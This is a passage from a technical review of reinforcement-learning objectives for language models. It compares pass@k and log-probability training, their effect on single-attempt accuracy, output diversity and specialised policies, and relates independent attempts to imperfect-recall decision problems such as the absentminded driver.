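Davis and Recht also describe how to follow log p exactly, by sampling until a fixed number of correct responses have appeared. This takes many samples on hard problems. When p = 0.01, for example, each correct response takes 100 samples on average.

Zheng's *RL2ML* (2026) weights each problem by approximately 1/p^γ, where p is the model's success rate on that problem and γ is adjustable. Ordinary training corresponds to γ = 0 and maximizing log p to γ = 1, while larger values put even more weight on hard problems. With 32 samples and one success, the successful sample's weight is 1/32 at γ = 0, 1 at γ = 1 and 16.5 at γ = 2. A large weight on a single success makes the update noisy. If the update's size is fixed, such a weight also leaves less of it for problems where progress may be easier. Zheng therefore argues, mathematically and with a stylized example,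 that γ should depend on the evaluation measure and the noise, and that γ = 1 is not always best.

### Fixed data and fresh samples

How a model divides probability among a problem's correct answers depends both on the problem's weight and on whether the model trains on a fixed set of responses or on fresh ones.

In the simplest model of a policy, each response has its own adjustable score, and a higher score means a higher probability. In the earlier problem, A has probability 0.15, B has 0.05, and a single wrong answer has 0.80. A appears three times as often as B among the correct samples, so its score at first rises three times as fast. This pushes the ratio of their probabilities above 3 to 1. If the training data are a fixed 3-to-1 mix of A and B, further training brings the ratio back down, because A's score falls once its probability exceeds its share of the data.

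When each step uses fresh samples, the new data also reflects A's larger lead, so nothing corrects it. By the time p reaches 0.97, A is about 22 times as likely as B. Dividing by n, by the number of correct samples or by the standard deviation affects only how fast the policy reaches this ratio. The ratio could be quite different in a language model, because its responses share parameters. But training can still favor the answer that was more common at the start, even if the verifier is exact and the objective rewards A and B equally.

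The backward divergence in BOND and variational best-of-N counteracts this because it compares the policy's probabilities with the target's. If the policy gives A more than its share in the target, A's credit falls relative to B's. With an exact verifier, the target keeps A and B in their original ratio, so this correction does not push B above one quarter of the correct responses. To raise B's share above that deliberately, the developer would need a reward that differs between A and B.

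## Does training for many attempts make a single attempt worse?

Training for many attempts often lowers the success rate of a single attempt, by about one to four percentage points in published experiments. But on problems that a model rarely solves, it can raise that rate far more than ordinary training does.

### The measured cost

Walder and Karkhanis trained the same models for pass@1, pass@2, pass@4 and pass@8, then compared them on new problems. They drew 16 samples per prompt and repeated each run with three random seeds. For mathematics, they used the MATH training and test problems. For coding, they trained on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and tested on HumanEval. The reward in coding training was the share of unit tests passed.

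| Success rate on new problems (%) | pass@1 after training with k = 1 | pass@1 after k = 8 | pass@16 after k = 1 | pass@16 after k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, MATH | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, MATH | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
| Gemma2-9B, coding | 37.7 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, coding | 67.4 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 |

In all four settings, every increase in k lowered pass@1 and raised pass@16. The smallest loss, about 1.5 points for Gemma on MATH, is only twice its standard error, but chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern. The first increase, to k = 2, caused most of Llama's loss on coding, lowering its pass@1 to 64.9%.

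With only two attempts per problem, the ranking reverses, and the models trained for pass@8 beat those trained for pass@1 in all four settings (for example, 44.4% to 42.0% for Gemma on coding). So training for pass@8 gives worse results for users who draw one sample, or who draw several but can't tell which is right.

Noisy updates cause part of the drop in pass@1. Walder and Karkhanis also tested Tang and colleagues' rule, which with 16 samples has to train for pass@16. In every setting, it did worse than Walder and Karkhanis's rule with k = 8, on pass@1 and even on pass@16. Takashiro and colleagues found a similar pattern with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks. Average pass@1 was 40.7% after GRPO, 37.2% with Walder and Karkhanis's rule and 39.9% with Takashiro and colleagues' centered rule. Pass@256 was 69.3%, 70.6% and 74.3%, respectively. Since both pass@k rules follow the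 same gradient on average, most of the 3.5-point loss with Walder and Karkhanis's rule in this experiment seems to come from how the rule estimates the gradient, not from the objective.

### Where single attempts improve

By contrast, training for pass@8 greatly improved single-attempt success on an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, an earlier version of the ARC puzzle benchmark. These puzzles are still hard for models of this size. Walder and Karkhanis trained on 80% of them until the models stopped solving new training puzzles, then tested on the rest. Gemma2-9B solved 2% of the test puzzles on a single attempt after ordinary training and 27% after training for pass@8. Its pass@16 was 8% after ordinary training and 45% after training for pass@8. For Llama 3.1-8B, the single-attempt rates were 3% and 30%. An entropy bonus, tuned for each model, reached only 4% and 8% respectively.

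Ordinary pass@1 training can stall on hard problems, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a problem has one correct and one wrong response, each with its own adjustable score, and let p be the probability of the correct one. When p is small, the pass@1 gradient changes the scores only slightly, and a given change in the scores has little effect on p. As a result, p rises at a rate proportional to p²(1 − p)², which is about 640 times slower at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.5. With the pass@8 weight, p rises from 1% to 10% about 6.5 times faster than with pass@1 at the same step size.

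Training for many attempts can end up improving the first one. Once the model solves a problem 10% of the time, a batch of 16 samples usually contains a success, so ordinary training can then raise the success rate. What the model learns from one problem may also help with others.

If every problem is about equally hard, though, the pass@8 weight mostly makes the updates larger, and a higher learning rate might do the same. An image classification test in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* suggests that a higher learning rate is not always enough. The researchers trained a classifier from scratch to choose among 1,000 labels, so its initial success rate was about 0.1%. Ordinary reinforcement learning barely improved it, and they had tried learning rates up to ten times higher than the one they chose for all methods. Training on log p, which gives rare successes much more weight,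 came close to standard supervised learning when they drew enough samples.

### How helping a hard problem can hurt an easy one

Training for pass@k can lower average pass@1 even though the two gradients point in the same direction on any single prompt, because an update that helps one prompt can hurt others. Barakat and colleagues explain that pass@k training puts extra weight on hard prompts, which can turn an update that would raise average pass@1 into one that lowers it.

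To make this precise, they give each prompt an agreement score. This is the inner product of the prompt's own pass@1 gradient with the average pass@1 gradient, which means multiplying the two gradients coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. A negative score means that a small step to improve this prompt would lower average pass@1. With the pass@k weight w = k(1 − p)^(k−1), they show that

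inner product of the average pass@k and pass@1 gradients = average of (w × agreement score)

If the weighted average of the agreement scores is negative, a small enough step along the pass@k gradient raises pass@k and lowers pass@1. The unweighted average can't be negative, because it equals the squared length of the average pass@1 gradient. The two objectives therefore conflict only if the weights are concentrated on prompts with negative scores.

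Suppose a model has two parameters. An easy problem, with p = 0.9, has gradient (2, 0), and a hard one, with p = 0.1, has gradient (−1, 0.5). The average pass@1 gradient is (0.5, 0.25), so the easy problem has an agreement score of 1 and the hard one has a score of −0.375. With equal weights, the average score is about 0.31. For k = 8, the hard problem has a weight of 3.83 and the easy one has a weight of less than a millionth, so the average of the weighted scores is about −0.72.

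The pass@8 gradient is then approximately (−1.91, 0.96). A step of 0.01 times this gradient lowers single-attempt success by 3.8 points on the easy problem and raises it by 2.4 points on the hard one, so average pass@1 falls by 0.7 points. Average pass@8 rises by about 4 points, because eight attempts still almost always solve the easy problem.

The conflict depends on k as well as on the gradients. With the same gradients but success rates of 0.5 and 0.3, the conflict would begin at k = 4. If improving on either problem also improved the other, no value of k would produce a conflict.

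### Testing for interference in language models

Barakat and colleagues first measured these quantities without training any model. They sampled 2,000 MATH problems and kept only those that a model almost always or almost never solved. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this left 464 easy problems and 86 hard ones in the main comparison. The average agreement score was 0.0028 with equal weights and −0.0011 with pass@k weights. The sign also changed from positive to negative for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

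This test makes a conflict easy to find. It leaves out medium-difficulty problems, and the easy ones are so numerous that they largely determine the average gradient. It also uses only the final layer's gradients. Judging by their weights, 38 of Llama's 86 hard problems had only one correct response in 32 samples, so the estimates for the most heavily weighted problems are noisy.

They also tested this more directly by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8. They did five separate runs, each with 2,000 MATH problems, adjusting only a small set of added parameters, and tested the model on 500 other problems. After 500 steps, pass@1 had fallen from 70.1% to 67.7%, while pass@8 had risen from 83.8% to 85.5%.

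They also tracked the cosine between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when perpendicular and −1 when opposite. It began at 0.03, was negative at step 125 and ended at −0.25. This fits the theory well, but they compared the trained model with its starting point, not with the same model trained for pass@1, so some of the decline could have come from the training setup.

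The coding results are weaker evidence. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, only 5.6% of HumanEval problem pairs interfered negatively. The five strongest cases were all between problems the model already solved at least 69% of the time. Pass@k training gives such problems little weight, so these pairs do not illustrate the proposed cause. However, the hard problems in the same test did tend to have negative agreement scores.

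### Slower learning, interference and hedging

A model trained for pass@8 can end up with a lower pass@1 than one trained for pass@1 without getting worse on any problem. On a problem the model solves half the time (p = 0.5), the pass@8 weight is 0.06, so the model improves about 16 times more slowly than under ordinary training with the same step size. This slower improvement could partly explain Walder and Karkhanis's results, because they compare models trained for different values of k. It cannot alone explain the results of Barakat and colleagues, whose model's pass@1 fell below its starting value.

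Hedging reduces pass@1 in a different way. In the earlier date example, the best policy for two attempts lowers pass@1 from 60% to 52%. Further training can't remove this drop, because the prompt doesn't show which format the tests require. But when two prompts are distinguishable, a sufficiently flexible model could learn to answer both correctly, even if its current gradients conflict.

The two causes can look the same in a gradient measurement. Barakat and colleagues illustrate interference with two prompts that have almost identical features but need opposite answers, so they are nearly as hard to tell apart as the two kinds of date request. One step of pass@10 training lowers average pass@1 from 0.48 to 0.46 and raises pass@10 from 0.83 to 0.95. A negative cosine in a language model therefore doesn't show whether the model could learn to tell the problems apart.

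Switching to pass@1 training is a more informative test of why pass@1 fell. If the cause is neglect or removable interference, pass@1 can recover while much of the gain in pass@k remains. If the cause is hedging, pass@1 recovers only as the model stops producing alternative answers. In the date example, returning to 60% on one attempt lowers pass@2 from 76% back to 60%.

When Walder and Karkhanis switched training from k = 8 to k = 1, the final model matched an ordinarily trained model on pass@1 and beat it for every larger number of attempts they tested. Hedging therefore can't explain all of the benefit of pass@8 training in that experiment.

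Barakat and colleagues also suggest limiting the largest weights, giving less weight to prompts that interfere, or removing the part of an update that would lower pass@1. They have not yet tested these remedies in full training runs.

### Training for many attempts first

Chen and colleagues tested the same order of training on larger models. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on Enigmata, a collection of logic and other puzzles. They also trained Seed1.5-VL-Small, a ByteDance model, for problems that include images. Each cell in the table gives pass@1 followed by pass@k.

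| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, puzzles | Qwen2.5-32B, puzzles | Seed1.5-VL-Small, problems with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7, 10.1 | 10.9, 21.6 | 62.9, 76.4 |
| pass@1 | 12.9, 21.3 | 45.2, 56.0 | 63.7, 78.9 |
| pass@k | 17.9, 29.8 | 44.5, 57.4 | 63.0, 80.0 |
| pass@k, then pass@1 | 30.8, 40.6 | 46.8, 57.9 | 64.4, 80.7 |

Combining pass@k training with ordinary training gave the best result for all three models, but the gain in pass@1 over ordinary training alone was 17.9 points for the 7B model and only 1.6 for the 32B model. On cryptography puzzles, the 7B model reached 1.2% after ordinary training, 14.0% after pass@k training and 96.9% after both. The 32B model already reached 95.8% on these puzzles with ordinary training, which may explain why it gained less overall.

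Chen and colleagues conclude that pass@k training doesn't harm single attempts. This is true of the 7B model, whose pass@1 on another reasoning benchmark, KORBench, also rose to 47.7%, compared with 37.7% after ordinary training. But pass@k training alone left the 32B and Seed models 0.7 points behind ordinary training on pass@1. These differences are small and the table has no error estimates, so neither this loss nor the later gain is certain for the larger model.

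The combined method also adds a stage of training, which could account for some of its advantage. But continuing ordinary training would probably not have been enough for the 7B model, since Chen and colleagues found elsewhere that pass@1 stopped improving in the later stages of ordinary training. They also found that the choice of k had little effect on whether a model escaped such a plateau. Training rewards on maze problems eventually became high with k = 4, 8 or 16, though larger values of k took longer. Raising the learning rate made training with k = 8 faster than with k = 4.

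### Keeping some weight on easy problems

Training on log p favors hard problems but still gives easy ones meaningful weight. With 16 samples, it gives a problem with p = 0.1 about seven times the weight of one with p = 0.9, whereas pass@8 gives it millions of times the weight. The weight never falls below 1, its value in ordinary training. This should reduce the neglect of easy problems, but it doesn't rule out interference. In the two-parameter example, a ratio of seven would still lower pass@1.

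*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* compares MaxRL, its method for training on log p, with several alternatives. In one experiment, a model with about 3 million parameters learned to navigate mazes. In another, SmolLM2-360M-Instruct trained for 50 passes over GSM8K, a fixed set of grade-school math problems. The table gives success rates in percent on new problems.

| Method | Mazes, pass@1 | Mazes, pass@256 | GSM8K, pass@1 | GSM8K, pass@1024 |
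|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6 | 43.0 | 29.3 | 48.8 |
| Walder and Karkhanis, k = 16 | 74.5 | 77.9 | 30.7 | 75.9 |
| MaxRL | 84.4 | 94.3 | 33.2 | 83.4 |

Neither of the methods that emphasize hard problems lowered pass@1 relative to GRPO. On GSM8K, however, GRPO reached its best pass@1 after about 10 passes over the data, and MaxRL took about 30 to overtake it. A developer who stopped training before then could have concluded that MaxRL makes single attempts worse.

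The researchers then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. On four benchmarks, MaxRL's pass@1 was similar to or higher than GRPO's. Its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the original model's in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark.

The paper describes this as up to 20 times better test-time efficiency, meaning that a model trained with GRPO would need up to 20 times as many samples to reach the same pass@k, assuming a perfect verifier. The factor ranged from 2.3 to 19.2 on the four main benchmarks. A small gain in pass@k can produce a large ratio because pass@k often rises slowly when there are already many samples. If doubling the number of samples adds one percentage point, a four-point lead is equivalent to having 16 times as many samples. The 4-billion-parameter model also did better than its GRPO counterpart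 when a majority vote chose the answer, so its advantage did not depend entirely on a perfect verifier.

*ReAPO* (2026), a more recent test on the same two Qwen3 models, compares GRPO with a training method that takes retries into account. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the new method finished ahead on most benchmarks, both on the first attempt and on pass@32. On the 4-billion-parameter model, it led on most benchmarks for the first 500 to 600 steps, after which both methods got worse on several tasks. The researchers think the training settings, which they had reused from the smaller model, may have been too aggressive for the larger one. They report the larger model's results from step 500.

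All the language models in these experiments have 9 billion parameters or fewer, except the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and Seed1.5-VL-Small, whose size Chen and colleagues do not give. Pass@1 improved most where ordinary training had stalled, so a stronger model might benefit only on problems hard enough that its ordinary training stalls too.

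## Do the attempts become more varied, and can they divide the work?

On the evidence so far, training for pass@k does little to make a model's correct solutions more varied. Rewarding variety directly increases it more, but independent attempts from one policy still often repeat one another. Attempts can divide the work reliably only if they come from different policies or if later attempts are conditioned on earlier ones.

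### How fine-tuning narrows a model's outputs

Ordinary fine-tuning often makes a model's attempts more alike, which researchers call diversity collapse. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning on reasoning tasks raises pass@1 while quickly lowering pass@k, and that later reinforcement learning does not restore pass@k.

In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured the narrowing directly as they fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on grade-school math. At several points in training, they drew 100 solutions to each test problem, counted the distinct final answers and distinct sequences of arithmetic operations, and used another model to judge how similar the solutions were in meaning. Variety fell on all three measures during training.

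Attempts at a problem can differ in wording, method or final answer. To find 15% of 80, a model might multiply 80 by 0.15 in one attempt, and in another take 10% and add half of that again. Both methods give 12. A third attempt might only reword the first, and a fourth might multiply by 1.5 by mistake and get 120. When only one answer is correct, different wording is nearly useless. Different answers help if the model gives similar probabilities to several of them, and different methods help if they fail on different problems.

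Variety in wording and variety in meaning can move in opposite directions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 15 tasks. On story prompts, the paper's measure of variety in wording rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the final reasoning model, while its measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

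Most of the loss came from supervised training. The reasoning model's supervised stage, which used solutions written by only two larger models, removed 62% of the base model's variety in meaning. A version trained on broader data lost 38% in its supervised stage and another 23% in training on preference pairs. Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% of its variety on average.

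Some of this loss of variety is desirable, because a model that stops making mistakes also stops giving many different wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct responses, 83% of the loss remained on an instruction-following test but only 38% on short Python problems. They removed the models' reasoning before measuring, so these figures don't show whether the reasoning varied.

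*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) disputes that reinforcement learning causes a collapse. It compares models before and after training and finds that pass@5 and pass@10 mostly rose, and that when they fell, pass@1 tended to fall too. This is good evidence that the models did not lose coverage at 5 or 10 attempts, but weaker evidence about variety, because pass@k can rise while the attempts become more alike.

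Dang and colleagues countered the loss of variety in supervised training, with little extra compute, by averaging the parameters of an early and a late version of the same model. The averaged model could beat the late version on pass@1 and the early version on pass@k, without any reward for variety.

### What pass@k cannot detect

Pass@k depends only on how often an attempt is correct, so two models can have the same pass@k but very different outputs. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, found such a case. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,500 grade-school math problems, using either GRPO or rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the shortest correct response to each problem. They ran each method with three random seeds and tested the models on 100 new problems.

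| | GRPO | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Change in randomness of each token (entropy) | −0.055 | +0.028 |
| Change in randomness of the final answer (entropy) | −0.164 | +0.091 |
| Change in distinct answers per problem | −1.30 | +0.56 |
| pass@1 | 63.4% | 57.1% |
| pass@8 | 91.4% | 91.0% |
| pass@32 | 96.9% | 97.2% |

All three measures of variety fell in every GRPO run and rose in every rejection-sampling run. Neither method consistently scored higher on pass@8 or pass@32, though the test could have missed a difference of two or three points. Those scores alone would not have shown that the two methods had opposite effects on variety.

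Accuracy explains much of the difference in distinct answers. With 32 attempts per problem, GRPO's 6.3-point lead in pass@1 means about two fewer wrong answers per problem, and only wrong answers can add to the count. Rath and colleagues therefore also compared the correct solutions alone. The share of distinct three-word sequences was 15% lower after GRPO, and adjusting for length barely changed this. But this share measures wording, so it doesn't show that the GRPO model used fewer methods.

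Variety rose after rejection sampling, even though keeping one correct response per problem can eliminate the alternatives. That loss of alternatives builds up over repeated rounds, and this training made only one pass over the problems. The fine-tuned model also had a slightly lower pass@1 than the starting model, so part of its added variety consisted of new mistakes.

### Rewarding evenness among correct solutions

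As the earlier example with answers A and B showed, reinforcement learning on fresh samples can favor whichever correct answer was more common at the start. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, add a penalty to counteract this. Their objective is

log p − τ × (divergence of the correct responses from an even split)

where τ sets the strength of the penalty and the divergence is the forward Kullback-Leibler divergence.

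The method keeps GRPO's total credit for correct samples the same but divides it differently. Suppose a batch contains three copies of correct answer A and one of correct answer B, and the policy is three times as likely to produce A as B. GRPO gives 75% of the credit to A and 25% to B. With τ = 0.5, the new rule gives A 62.5% and B 37.5%, and with τ = 1 it gives each half. A correct answer that doesn't appear in the batch still gets no credit, so the method can protect rare solutions only when the policy already samples them.

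The table shows average pass@1 and pass@64, in percent, on five mathematics benchmarks. The middle column uses Chen and colleagues' pass@k rule.

| Model | GRPO | Pass@k training | Uniform-Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8, 74.8 | 35.1, 77.9 | 39.7, 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4, 79.7 | 42.7, 79.9 | 47.6, 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1, 68.4 | 28.8, 71.1 | 33.9, 73.2 |

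The new method raised pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points over GRPO. It lowered pass@1 by about two points on the smallest model and by almost nothing on the others. Pass@k training lowered pass@1 by five to seven points, more than in the experiments described earlier. Individual benchmarks are noisy. The largest gain over GRPO, 13 points on the 2024 AIME competition with Qwen2.5-7B, amounts to four of 30 problems.

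Lochab and colleagues also measured variety among correct solutions, as the share of a solution's mathematical expressions that appear in no other correct solution to the same problem. The average was 18.2% after GRPO, 18.7% after pass@k training and 21.5% with the new method. Pass@k training therefore produced hardly more variety than GRPO, even though it raised average pass@64 on all three models. This is expected, because the credit a correct solution receives under the pass@k rules does not depend on how it differs from other correct solutions.

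The theory behind the method treats each correct response as a distinct strategy, but the training formula uses the probability of the exact text. A rare wording of a common strategy can therefore earn as much extra credit as a rare strategy. The gain in distinct expressions suggests that training changed more than phrasing, but two solutions can contain different expressions and still follow the same strategy.

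Lochab and colleagues prove that splitting probability evenly among correct solutions is the safest choice if some of them might stop working and nothing is known about which. But a method known to work on more new problems than another should get more of the probability.

### Rewarding a whole set of attempts

Another approach scores several attempts together, including how much they differ. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, multiply two quantities:

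score of a set = average reward × share of distinct strategies

In one study, every attempt in a set received the same credit, based on how the set's score compared with other sets' scores. The study tested this on small networks that moved through grid worlds, and counted two attempts as distinct if they visited different rooms. On a task that required picking up objects, the success rate reached 63%, compared with 56% for the best standard method tested.

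*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to language models. For each problem, the model writes several responses, and a second language model groups them by strategy. The algorithm forms many smaller sets from these responses and scores each set. A response's credit is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all the sets.

Under this rule, a wrong answer can gain probability while correct ones lose it. Suppose three of four responses solve a problem by the same method and the fourth fails with a new method. In sets of three, the three correct responses score 1 × 1/3 = 0.33, while any two of them plus the wrong one score 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.44. The wrong response therefore gets a credit of about +0.03 and each correct one about −0.01. A pass@k reward would never give a wrong response more credit than a correct one.

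Orney and colleagues intend this to keep the model trying promising strategies before they succeed. But the objective can also reward failure when there are no other solutions to find. Suppose only one method solves a problem, and every wrong attempt uses a different new method. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected score with sets of four is p − 0.75p², which is highest at p = 2/3. A model that always solves the problem would score 0.25, while one that fails a third of the time would score 0.33. A final stage of pass@1 training might correct this.

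The papers on both methods emphasize that all attempts in a set share credit, unlike in Tang and colleagues' rule. This difference is smaller than it sounds, because that rule only subtracts a baseline, which leaves the average update unchanged. The training goal changes because of the reward for distinct strategies.

In experiments with Qwen3-4B-Base, Poly-EPO improved pass@k on mathematics tests by up to 20% over the alternatives. The average number of strategies among correct responses rose steadily during training, whereas under GRPO it began to fall after about 200 steps. However, the same judge model both rewarded and counted the strategies, so some of the increase could come from responses that it wrongly classed as using different strategies, a risk that Orney and colleagues acknowledge. Responses to the same problem also diverged earlier in the text than after GRPO, but a different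 opening phrase is enough to produce that result.

*SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026) does not need to measure variety. The model writes several independent attempts, then reads them in groups and writes new answers from each group. A group's score is the share of those answers that are correct. Each original attempt gets the average score of the groups it was in, minus the overall average, so even a wrong attempt gets credit if it contains a helpful idea. The model also learns to write better final answers from the attempts it reads.

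With the same token budget for training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way needed up to 11 times fewer independent attempts than one trained with GRPO to reach the same pass@k. When each model repeatedly combined its attempts into new ones, the first model's accuracy was up to 13.5% higher. Its token choices also lost less randomness during training. None of these results directly shows that the attempts used a wider range of methods, but variety matters here only if it improves the final answer.

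### Why independent attempts repeat one another

Even a perfectly even spread over methods does not make independent attempts divide the work. Suppose a policy uses each of five methods 20% of the time. The chance that five attempts use all five methods is

5! / 5⁵ = 120 / 3,125 = 3.84%

Any uneven spread lowers the chance further. With an even spread, the five attempts use only 3.4 different methods on average, and it takes 21 attempts to have a 95% chance of using all five.

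The 3.84% figure overstates the harm because pass@k doesn't require every method to appear. If exactly one of the five methods solves the problem, five independent attempts include it 67% of the time. Assigning one method to each attempt would raise this to 100%. As long as every attempt is sampled independently from the same policy, no training objective can close that gap unless the model learns which method the problem needs.

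### One policy for each attempt

Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026), in *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, train several policies together and take one attempt from each. To save memory, the policies share one frozen language model, and each has its own adapter, a small set of added parameters. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is then

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

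where p₁ to pₖ are the policies' success rates on the problem. For a given average success rate, this chance is lowest when all the policies are equally good at the problem. It therefore pays for them to specialize.

During training, each of five policies makes one attempt at a problem. If m of them succeed, the algorithm picks one success at random and gives it credit of 1 − m/5, while all the other attempts get zero. The reward doesn't include a measure of variety. But a policy gets 0.8 when it alone succeeds and at most 0.2 when four succeed, so it learns mainly from problems that the others fail.

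The table compares this with a single policy trained with the same credit rule and five attempts per problem. Each cell gives pass@1 followed by pass@5, in percent, averaged over three runs. For the five policies, pass@1 is their average success rate.

| Task | One policy | Five policies |
|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic expressions | 93.4, 95.5 | 32.5, 99.7 |
| Knights and knaves (logic puzzles) | 56.8, 90.6 | 39.8, 93.2 |
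| Sudoku on a 4 × 4 grid | 40.9, 74.2 | 34.6, 80.3 |
| GSM-Symbolic (math word problems) | 52.1, 85.5 | 56.6, 90.4 |

The policies did specialize. When each Sudoku adapter gave its most likely answer, exactly one of the five was right on 44% of the puzzles, and all five were right on only 6%. One chart in the paper presents these figures as shares of the puzzles that at least one adapter solved. The adapters solved different puzzles, but they may not have used different methods. On the arithmetic task, where the policies were separate small networks, they clearly differed in which operations they favored.

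Extra parameters do not explain the Sudoku result. A single adapter with five times the rank, which has as many trainable parameters as the five adapters combined, still had a pass@5 of 74.2%. On knights and knaves, however, the larger adapter reached 92.5%, so extra parameters could account for most of the gain there.

The adapters work well only when used together. On Sudoku, five attempts from the best single adapter solved 46% to 48% of the puzzles, far below the 74% from the ordinary policy. Choosing an adapter at random for each attempt also did worse than the ordinary policy on three of the four tasks. A user who wants one answer would therefore often do better with the ordinary policy, unless there is a way to identify which adapter suits the problem.

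The size of the benefit also depends on the training setup. With Tang and colleagues' credit rule, the average gain on Sudoku shrank from 6.1 to 2.5 points, and one run gained only 0.8. With eight policies instead of five, the average gain was 2.2 points. Mahajan and colleagues found that five independently trained adapters did worse on Sudoku than five trained together, but each independent adapter had only a fifth as many training steps, to keep the total computation equal.

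### Attempts that can see earlier ones

A single policy can also divide the work if each attempt is conditioned on the earlier ones. In the date example, where A is right for 60% of users and B for 40%, the model can try A first and switch to B if A fails.

| How the two attempts work | First attempt succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Both always give A | 60% | 60% |
| Independent, with the best mix for pass@2 | 52% | 76% |
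| One policy gives A and another gives B | 60% if A goes first | 100% |
| The second attempt avoids the first answer | 60% | 100% |

If the model sees its first answer before making a second attempt, pass@1 and pass@2 no longer conflict, because the model doesn't have to hedge on the first attempt. It doesn't need to be told that the first answer was wrong, because it can just give a different one, as in the ARC contest.

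If feedback is available, the model can also stop once it succeeds. When one of five equally likely answers is right, a model that rules out each failed answer needs three attempts on average, compared with five for a model that samples independently. But the attempts have to run one after another, whereas separate policies can work at the same time. The model also has to read a growing record of earlier attempts.

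*SPIRAL* lies between these approaches, since its first attempts run in parallel and only later attempts take them as input. The model isn't told which earlier attempts failed, so it has to judge them itself. It can reuse a good step from a wrong solution instead of only ruling out that solution's answer, but it can also be misled if the earlier attempts share a mistake.

For problems that require long calculations, ruling out a failed answer is safer than ruling out the method behind it. Suppose only one of five methods suits a problem, but calculation slips mean it gives the right answer only half the time. Trying each method once succeeds 50% of the time, not much better than the 41% from five independent attempts. If the model rules out only the wrong answer, it can return to the right method and redo the calculation.

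## Does this training teach a model to reason about its whole policy?

Pass@k training does not require a model to reason about its whole policy, and no published experiment appears to test whether it teaches a model to do so. Pass@k does score the whole policy, because it depends on how the policy spreads its probability across responses. Training can also produce the same mix of answers that someone planning all the attempts together would choose. Neither fact shows that the model considers its other attempts while writing a response, or that it would do so on a new kind of problem.

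A model that did think about its other attempts could do so in two ways. In per-decision reasoning, it chooses the best response for one attempt while taking the other attempts as fixed. In policy-level reasoning, it chooses a rule, knowing that all its attempts will follow it. Decision theorists have studied this difference in problems about agents that forget.

### A driver who forgets

An agent has imperfect recall if it forgets something it once knew. The standard example is the absentminded driver, which Piccione and Rubinstein introduced in 1997. A driver comes to junction X and then, if he continues, to junction Y. The junctions look the same, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. In the version given in *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (2025), his payoff is 0 if he leaves at X, 4 if he leaves at Y and 1 if he continues past both.

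The driver can't plan to continue at X and leave at Y, because he can't tell them apart. If he always leaves, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1. If he continues with probability c at each junction, his expected payoff is

4c(1 − c) + c² = 4c − 3c²

This is highest at c = 2/3, where it equals 1.33, so the best plan is random.

Independent attempts at a prompt have the same structure as decisions by a forgetful agent, since no attempt can see the others. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that one agent running as several copies can count as a single forgetful agent, because one copy does not know what another just knew. The paper excludes plans in which the agent flips a coin once and follows the result at every decision, since remembering the result would be a form of memory, and independent attempts can't share a coin flip either.

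An agent with perfect recall that faces no opponents never needs to randomize. This is why the conflict between pass@1 and pass@2 disappeared in the earlier example where the second attempt could see the first.

### Judging a policy before and during the attempts

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) compares three standards for a policy. A policy is ex ante optimal if no other policy has a higher expected payoff, calculated before the first decision. The driver's plan with c = 2/3 meets this standard.

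The other standards concern whether an agent in the middle of the problem would want to change its behavior. That depends on what the agent believes about its situation and what it assumes about its other decisions.

One standard combines causal decision theory with generalized thirding. Causal decision theory assumes that changing this decision leaves all the others unchanged. Generalized thirding weights each possible position by how often the agent expects to be there. Under the best plan, the driver always reaches X and reaches Y two-thirds of the time, so he gives X a probability of 0.6 and Y 0.4. Leaving now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 if he is at X and 1 if he is at Y, which also averages to 1.6. He has no reason to change his plan, so it is an equilibrium. Always continuing is not an equilibrium, because he would then think each junction equally likely, and leaving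 just this once would be worth 2 instead of 1.

The remaining standard combines evidential decision theory with generalized double halving. Evidential decision theory assumes that if the agent changes its behavior at one decision point, it makes the same change at every decision point that looks the same. Generalized double halving weights each complete history by its probability, regardless of how many decisions it contains. For the driver, this gives the formula 4c − 3c² again, so c = 2/3 is the only equilibrium.

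(The names come from the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. A coin toss determines whether Beauty wakes once or twice, and she forgets any earlier waking. "Thirders" think that on waking she should give the single-waking outcome a probability of 1/3, while "halvers" think 1/2.)

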